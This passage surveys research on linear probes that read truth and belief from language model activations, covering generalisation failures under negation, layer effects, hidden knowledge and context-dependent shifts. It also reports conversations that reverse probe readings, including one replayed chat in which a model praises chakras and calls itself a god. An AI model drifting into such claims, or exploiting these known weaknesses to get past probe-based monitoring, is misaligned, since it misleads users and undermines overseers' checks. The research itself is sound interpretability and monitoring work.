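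Jansma tried this on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, but its scores for paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 only partly helps. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, it should also have score 1 − x, so x must be 0.5. But no score is right for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should get 1, and otherwise it is false and should get 0.

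The argument is sound, but it applies to non-linear probes and to people as well as to directions. If you have to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", you can't answer correctly. The argument also has no bearing on how accurate a probe is on ordinary sentences. A probe that is allowed to give no verdict can avoid the error. If it gives none on Jansma's sentence, the sentence is false but the probe hasn't misclassified it.

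A belief probe is correct if its output matches what the model believes, whether or not that belief is true. Suppose Jansma's sentence were about a belief probe, and the probe indicated that the model believes the sentence is false. The sentence would then be true and the model would be mistaken, but the probe would have read its belief correctly. The contradiction returns only if the model can work out the probe's output and then forms the correct belief about the sentence, which requires settling that belief after the point at which the probe reads the activations. This could happen, but only for sentences about the probe. Jansma's argument therefore rules out using a probe to define truth, but it places almost no limit on reading what a model believes about cities or medicine.

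### A belief we can calculate

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, created a setting where we can say exactly what a model ought to believe given what it has read, which was not possible in the tests so far. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a token at each step. A reader sees only the tokens. One of these processes, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. Each state produces a different token 77% of the time.

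Someone who knows the process can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden state is after each token. Let η be the current list of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of producing token x while moving from one to the other. The new list is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the probabilities become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the process is probably in state 1. Suppose the next token is B, which has this table:

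| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

To find the new value for state 2, we multiply the old probabilities by the entries in its column and add the results:

0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 = 0.0967

The same calculation gives 0.0579 for state 1 and 0.0085 for state 3. The three values add up to 0.163, the probability of seeing B at this point. Dividing each value by this total gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for states 1, 2 and 3, so state 2 is now the most likely. If the tokens had come in the order B, A, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 would be swapped.

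Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely. In the example, A moves the point from the centre most of the way to the corner for state 1, and B then moves it towards the corner for state 2. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside the original. After many tokens, the possible points form a fractal made of copies within copies.

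The transformer had four layers and 64 numbers per activation, and it learned only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three calculated probabilities from its final activations, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly two percentage points. A regression fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the rest. When the researchers assigned the probabilities to the wrong sequences, the regression put every point near the centre, so it could not have created the fractal by itself.

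The activations also contained information that isn't needed to predict the next token. In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but the model must retain the first to predict the third. Distances between belief states in the activations closely matched the calculated distances (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations from all the layers, so a probe on any single layer would have missed it.

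Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers used these representations to update their predictions. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task without the linear form, so the task doesn't require it.

Their processes had only three to five hidden states, and later work has looked for similar geometry in more complicated settings. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extended the theory to several hidden processes at once. In pretrained language models, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curved representations of the models' estimates about sequences of numbers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found only one case that both prediction and intervention supported. Such shapes can also appear without representing any probabilities, when several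 features each cover a different part of a range of contexts.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking English by steering a Gemma model along one of eight directions as it wrote. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model trained on this text represented the calculated probabilities with an R² of 0.49. Its activations revealed the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But a control model trained on text in which the variable jumped between all eight states at random reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the effects of the eight directions on the text, and only a small part from learning which state tends to follow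 which.

"Belief" here means a probability distribution over the hidden states of whatever is producing the text. This differs from holding a sentence true, which is an attitude to a claim about the world. A model given an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat should assign a very high probability to the author believing this, and should predict more claims of the same kind. Both predictions can be right without the model holding it true that the Earth is flat.

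The two also differ in what makes them correct. After A and B, the right belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), even if the process is in state 3. Jerpelea's ideal observer makes the best possible use of the evidence and still picks the wrong state almost a quarter of the time. Datasets of true and false statements don't include such probabilities, because their labels show only whether each statement is true. A model trained on misleading text could therefore hold the belief its evidence supports and still be marked wrong.

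## How far truth directions generalise

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires one decoding method to work for every subject. Researchers test this by training a probe on some statements and applying it to statements on a different subject or in a different form. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran an early test of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and recorded the activations of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, mostly with good accuracy.

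Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Their classifiers correctly classified 69% to 97% of the statements on a new subject. The highest figures came from an added dataset about capitals, which overlaps heavily with the one about cities. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

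| Statements tested | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, with no negated statements in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

The classifiers in the middle row scored below the 50% or so that guessing would give, so they had learned something that tends to reverse when a statement gains a "not". For example, a classifier that detects whether the words of a statement belong together would give a high score to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The extra training helped little, even though these classifiers had seen every fact in its original form and hundreds of negations on another subject. The results for companies were similar.

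Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably not found a representation of truth. This doesn't show that the model had none, because a classifier with three hidden layers can fit its training labels in many ways, and it might have learned a different way with better training data.

### Simple statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark built datasets that each cover one subject in one sentence form, so that they could change either and test the effect on a probe.

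| Dataset | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." |
| Negated cities | The same statements with "not" |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." |
| Negated Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." |
| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", or "smaller than" |
| Pairs of cities | Two statements about cities, joined by "and" or by "or" |
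| Statements from earlier studies | Companies, common claims and assorted facts |
| Likely text | Text that states no fact and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word |

The datasets are designed to remove superficial cues to whether a statement is true. False statements about cities name each country about as often as true ones do, so a country name such as "China" doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. In the statements joined by "and", each half is true with a probability of 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so the whole statement is true half of the time (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

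The last dataset tests whether a probe merely detects probable text. In ordinary statements, truth and probability are correlated, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words in the largest LLaMA-2 model. Adding "not" to the statements made the correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

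Their main probe was the difference of means, θ. Before testing it on a dataset with a new kind of statement, they subtracted that dataset's average activation so that the threshold could stay at zero.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Wording alone can't explain this, because Garg's text predictor did no better than chance on the same transfer. The truth probes also detected more than probability, since probes for likely text did well on Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

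Training on statements together with their opposites helped the probes generalise. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mostly helped with negated statements about Spanish words. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones raised the average accuracy on the other datasets, which don't involve numbers.

To find out whether the models used these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them a few labelled examples followed by a Spanish statement and the words "This statement is:". They then added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured the effect on

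D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

Suppose D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises the average for the false ones to 0.59. The effect is (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The table gives the real effects, first for making false statements seem true and then for the reverse.

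| Training data | Method | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
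| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities can thus reverse a model's true-or-false answers about Spanish words, which is much stronger evidence of a shared representation than accuracy alone. The direction for likely text (last row) also had a large effect, although it classifies truth badly, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. They suspect the test is partly responsible. It used only Spanish statements without "not", where truth and probability nearly coincide, so it can hardly distinguish a push towards "true" from a push towards "plausible". In the larger model, though, the likely-text direction was far worse than the truth directions at making the model treat true statements as false.

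### Why "not" reverses a probe

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They found that truth takes up two dimensions. Along a general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on the positive side whether or not they are negated. Along a second direction, t_P, true statements lie on the positive side if they are affirmative and on the negative side if they are negated.

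| Statement | Truth | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is in Spain | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

Researchers call t_P the polarity direction, but in effect it gives the truth of a statement with any "not" removed. It is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France. It doesn't record whether a statement contains "not", since the first two statements have opposite signs.

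We find the two directions by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This gives t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones. Then t_G points along t_A + t_N, and t_P points along t_A − t_N.

Suppose the activations lie at a distance g from zero along t_G and a distance h along t_P, and the two directions are perpendicular. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (g, h). It gives true affirmative statements a score of g² + h² and true negated ones a score of g² − h², and false statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if g is larger than h, and labels true ones false and false ones true if h is larger.

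| Statement | g = 1, h = 2 | g = 1, h = 1 | g = 2, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | 3 | 0 | −3 |

All three probes classify every affirmative statement correctly. On the negated statements, the first labels every true statement false and every false one true, the second does no better than chance, and the third is always correct.

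This model also explains why negated training data helps. If half the training statements contain "not", the t_P components cancel, so the true statements average (g, 0) and the false ones (−g, 0). The difference of means then points exactly along t_G.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the reversal in a small Qwen2.5 model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

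The balance between g and h may change across layers. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that cities and negated cities separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. In the toy model, the cosine between t_A and t_N is (g² − h²)/(g² + h²), which rises from negative through zero to positive as g overtakes h. Marks and Tegmark guessed that early layers represent how closely two things are associated, and that later layers turn this into something closer to truth.

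### Counting cities and checking sums

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used nine tasks to follow this process layer by layer and test whether the result also holds for statements that a model has to work out.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall a fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
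| F2 | Recall two facts | Both Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Count for two countries among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
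| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The false sums are off by 1 to 10, so that wrong answers aren't obvious. The main results come from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each task at every layer, using the last token.

The F0 probe was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC was close to 0 on F1, which contains the same kind of statement with "not", meaning that it ranked nearly every false F1 statement above nearly every true one. From the middle layers onwards, it also worked well on F1.

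The shares of truth-related variance along Bürger and colleagues' two directions fit this change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1. In the toy model, variance is proportional to the square of the distance, so these shares are close to the case with g = 1 and h = 2, where the probe gets negated statements backwards. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers, not a general property of truth in language models. Researchers who study only one layer can easily mistake an intermediate stage for the final one.

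The probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, but those for the harder tasks (F4, F5 and arithmetic) reached their best scores in much later layers. At layer 12, the probe for A1 still had an AUROC of about 0.65. F3 behaves like the easy tasks, probably because a model can check whether both cities are in the country instead of counting. With three cities in the list, the best AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists made little further difference.

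Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. Probes trained on the simple sums in A1 got much worse on the slightly longer sums in A2, and worse again on A3. Yet the A1 probe averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, which include statements about cities and involve no arithmetic. The subject of a statement seems to matter less for transfer than how much the model has to compute before it reaches the end.

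One explanation is that the model hasn't computed by then whether the statement is true, so a general truth probe has nothing to read. Poulis and colleagues reply that truth must be readable in F4 because a probe trained on it scores 0.82. But a rough estimate of the count could produce that score. For example, a model that represents only that several of the cities are German could reject "exactly 0" without computing the exact number. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly when asked, so the failures may partly reflect the models' limits. The harder statements are also longer. The tests covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of which write out their reasoning first.

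### The effect of asking

Most truth probes are applied to statements given to a model without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and the word "Answer:" after them. With this added text, the truth directions for F0 to F2 were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. For F0 and F1, probes trained on bare statements performed much worse at some layers when the question was present. However, different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

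The question also helped some probes generalise. The A1 probe's average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred poorly before, reached 0.96. Counting remained difficult whatever the instruction. In the two Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts.

Control prompts show that the instruction is only part of the cause. Putting the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." before a statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but by less, and did not improve transfer. When the question came first but "Answer:" was left out, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. The model may represent truth differently, or more prominently, when it is about to give a verdict. In any case, a probe trained on bare statements may not be reliable in a conversation that asks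 for a verdict.

### One notion of truth or several

Several other studies found that probes fail when the task changes. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, which is different from testing whether a model recognises a true statement written by someone else. Their probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that require different skills, and they concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. Haller and colleagues (2025) altered the wording of statements in ways unlike the training data and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested. Ying and colleagues (2026) proposed that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that these can fail to transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

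Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared the difference-of-means directions between right and wrong answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use separate directions for different kinds of correctness.

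But low similarity between directions is a poor guide to whether a direction works elsewhere. In the small Qwen model, the science and biology directions had a similarity below 0.16, yet choosing answers with the science direction raised accuracy in biology by 20.4 percentage points over using the model's own probabilities, about as much as it did in science. Each direction came from only about fifty questions, and noise in such small samples makes two directions look less alike than they are. Measuring a direction's accuracy on other tasks is more informative. The science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction trained on TruthfulQA itself. It lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, which isn't surprising because a natural continuation need not be true.

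Liu and colleagues (2024) confirmed that probes trained on one task fail on others, but found that transfer improved when they trained on more than 40 datasets at once. Better results on new tasks suggest that the tasks' truth directions have at least some component in common. If two tasks used the unrelated directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a probe along (1, 1, 0) would work for both, but it would not help with a new task that used (0, 0, 1). Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found strong transfer from simple statements to their logical transformations, and weaker transfer to general knowledge questions. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of those questions explains the difference, but the questions also cover many more subjects and can be ambiguous.

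In a July 2026 study, Vicidomini computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as people's mother tongues and the makers of products, in fourteen models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Each fact came as a pair of affirmative statements that differed in one word or phrase. The directions were not all the same, but their arrangement was similar from model to model. If the directions for mother tongues and official languages were close together in one model, they tended to be close together in others.

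To measure this, Vicidomini listed the cosine similarities between all 528 pairs of directions in each model and correlated the lists. Noise limits how high such a correlation can be. If repeated measurements on one model agree at 0.80 and on another at 0.90, the two models can agree at most at

√(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

so an observed correlation of 0.68 would count as 0.68/0.85 = 0.8. After this correction, the agreement averaged 0.798, and it was positive for all 91 pairs of models. In an early layer the arrangement was almost unrelated across the models tested, which suggests that the models compute it rather than inherit it from the words.

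Truth directions for different kinds of fact can be arranged the same way everywhere without sharing a common direction. Suppose direction A has a positive cosine with B, and B with C, but A has a negative cosine with C. Reversing any one direction changes two of the three signs, so at least one cosine is always negative. The share of such conflicting triples ranged from 1.7% in an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 30.5% in OLMo-2-1B. There would be almost none if every direction were mostly a common direction plus a little noise, which fits the Gemma result but not the OLMo one. However, OLMo lacked a readable truth direction for more than half of the 33 kinds of fact, so noise could account for many of its conflicts.

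In a small Qwen model, Vicidomini also compared a full linear probe with the single direction along which true and false statements differed most.

| Statements | Largest-difference direction | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| Assorted facts, many unknown to the model | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Assorted facts mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini interprets the gaps as truth information that one direction cannot capture. But logistic regression also scores each statement by projecting it onto a single direction. The last row shows that the direction of largest difference is a bad choice for mixed statements, and that another direction sorts the same mixture fairly well. Even leaving out the full stop at the end of each statement turned the overall direction by more than 60 degrees, although the arrangement of the separate directions stayed largely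 the same.

These results support a truth direction that short factual statements partly share, but not one that covers every task. How such directions form may partly explain this. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that they arise because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. If so, training would push a model to recognise the kinds of falsehood that cluster together in its data, and these may not include miscounted lists of cities.

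### Hidden knowledge and the model's own output

A probe that works on new statements may still be of little use if the model's output contains the same information. Many papers report that models encode more information than appears in their output, but the comparison depends on how one reads the output.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid because of a single change, such as an added "not". The very small model Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759.

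The model seemed to have knowledge that it never expressed. However, Villuri and colleagues also looked at the model's scores for the two possible answers, using the margin

m = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

Suppose the scores for "YES" and "NO" are 9 and 4 for a valid conclusion, and 7 and 5 for an invalid one. The margins are 5 and 2. Both are positive, so the model outputs "YES" both times, but a threshold of 3.5 would separate them. The real model showed a similar pattern. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe, and they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back towards zero.

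In Qwen3-8B the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe's advantage had shrunk from about 0.08 to less than 0.01. On this task, most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output scores. A second task asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, and the wording gave no clues to the answer. For short paths the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the activations contained information beyond the output scores. For long paths both were close to guessing.

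*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) measured how much a model's activations add to its output when predicting its mistakes. They added information in all four cases reported here, though usually not much. On multiple-choice questions, including activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but the identifiers were such strong cues that there was little left to gain.

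*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations predict the correctness of an answer better than features of the question alone. Activations improved the prediction by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure facts. The paper suggests that this is because correctness depends partly on the world, so a model that has a fact wrong may contain no trace of the error. The activations must contain the decision to refuse a question, however, because the model makes that decision itself.

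Probes tend to show larger gains when they are compared with a weaker reading of the model's output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model on the activations, trained on a few dozen examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the written answer is a single number, which leaves out information in the probabilities behind it. The labelled examples can also correct a consistent error, such as estimating every region's income 20% too low. This correction can't explain the whole gain, because the method also worked for some statistics without labelled examples of them.

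Armstrong and colleagues found gains of up to 32 points on science questions and 52 on TruthfulQA. Their baseline was the probability a model gives to the text of each answer on its own, which is usually a weaker method than showing the model all the options and letting it choose. On TruthfulQA, some of the gain could also come from detecting the more cautious style of the right answers. The advantage disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Using the science direction to choose among five of a model's answers to each trivia question gave a correct one 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since the direction came from short exam answers and the model wrote longer ones.

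## Whose view a truth probe reads: context, conversation and persona

Most of the tests so far gave a model a single statement with little or no text before it. In practice, statements appear inside documents and conversations, where a probe's score might reflect the model's own view, what is true in that context, or what a character would say.

Suppose a novel takes place in a world where Australia moved its capital to Sydney in 1950, and a character called Ned wrongly thinks the capital is Melbourne.

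| Statement | The model's own view | In the novel | According to Ned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | False | False |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | True | False |
| Melbourne is the capital of Australia | False | False | True |

A probe that scores the Sydney statement as true after a chapter of this novel is tracking the context. If it scores the Melbourne statement as true while the model writes Ned's lines, it is tracking the character. Without the novel, all three kinds of probe would score the Canberra statement as true, so we can't distinguish them by their accuracy on bare statements.

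### What the text asserts and what a character believes

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a premise changes a probe's score for a later statement. They used Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some prompts describe a picture. For example, one says that the description "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, and the probe then scores the claim that the children are wet. Other prompts give facts from school science, and the probe scores an answer to a multiple-choice question.

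The researchers also made versions that call the premise incorrect. Suppose the text says it is incorrect that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. A model that trusts the text should no longer treat this premise as a reason to think that New York's shortest days are in December. A model that trusts its own knowledge should ignore the word "incorrect". Let p₀ be the probe's score for the later statement without the premise, p₊ its score when the text calls the premise correct, and p₋ its score when the text calls it incorrect. Schouten and colleagues calculate one error for each assumption:

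error if the model trusts the text = (p₋ − p₀) / (p₊ − p₀), or 0 if this is negative

error if the model trusts itself = |p₋ − p₊| / |p₊ − p₀|

With scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the errors are 0.33 and 0.67, so the probe's output is closer to what we would expect if the model trusted the text. The table gives average scores in Llama-2-7B for difference-of-means probes trained on prompts with premises.

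| Material | Later statement | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Supported by the premise | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| School science | Contradicted by the premise | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Pictures | Supported by the premise | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Pictures | Contradicted by the premise | 0.16 | 0.23 |

In the science questions, the probe followed the text: calling the premises incorrect removed almost all of their effect, even though they were facts the model may well have known. For pictures, the word "incorrect" made little difference. The model couldn't see any picture, so it had no view of its own about the premise to trust, as the formulas would imply it did. The probe may instead have responded to how well the two sentences fit together.

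For many of the probes trained on statements without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters also changed the score about as much as the relevant premise did. Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama-2-7B where a probe both beat chance on the science questions and was unaffected by the premises, so choosing a different layer doesn't isolate the model's own view. In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning made the probes' scores follow the text's assertions more closely.

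The direction seems to play some part in how the model combines the sentences. In Llama-2-13B, moving an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probe's later scores by up to about ten percentage points for statements the premise supported, and raised them for statements it contradicted. The experiment did not measure the effect on the model's answers.

To separate what is true in the context from what a character believes, we need stories in which the character is mistaken. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like this. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she doesn't, "The pitcher contains oat milk" is false in the story but true according to Noor.

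Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads predicted what was true in the story. Probes on most heads were no better than chance at predicting what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so we can read the same statement as true or false from one activation, depending on the direction we use.

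The researchers then steered the model along a direction for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about mistaken characters and fell from 95% to 85% on questions about characters who were right. Random directions had almost no effect. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which the model got both versions right barely changed (37% to 38%), so steering there may mostly have shifted which answer the model tended to give.

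Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing view of the story as the model's own belief, but the model has no view about an invented pitcher of milk apart from what the story tells it. Their probes distinguish what is true in the story from what a character believes. They don't show whether either can be distinguished from what the model would hold true without the story.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using questions that a model can answer without context. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, then checked the results by hand. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word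 "Yes".

For each question, the researchers supplied both answers in turn and read the activation at the answer itself. This also shows how the model represents answers it would never give. They trained a logistic-regression probe on general questions, mostly basic science, and summarised its scores φ as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)

For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the probe might give "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2, which adds 3 − (−2) = 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that the probe ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

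In the first test, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two examples followed, one with the reply that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin on new science questions fell after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes in Qwen3 14B.

The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, and the model had probably not changed its mind about sound in space. In ordinary conversations the situation calls for the factual answer, because developers train models to answer factually, so the original training questions could not separate the factual answer from the one the situation called for.

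Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the facts. The new probe had to find a direction that identified the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers. This is similar to adding negated statements to the training data, which cancels the polarity direction.

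### Replayed conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then used the new probe on two longer conversations. One came from earlier research and was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The researchers inserted these scripts into Gemma's context as if it had written the replies, and tested it after each turn. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly at the start and after each full conversation.

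| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Similarly, the probe's margins stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The researchers counted denials as the factual answers to questions about consciousness, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is a better test because the correct answers are clearer.

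The retrained probe still worked under an explicit instruction to reverse every answer but failed in a conversation with no such instruction. Occasional checks with general science questions would have revealed little wrong with the probe.

Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the subject. When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the results were similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies brought the margin much of the way back, but it stayed negative.

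Stories had a weaker effect when the conversation clearly presented them as fiction. After the user asked for a story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had. A claim therefore seems to affect the probe less when the model reads about it than when the model appears to have made it.

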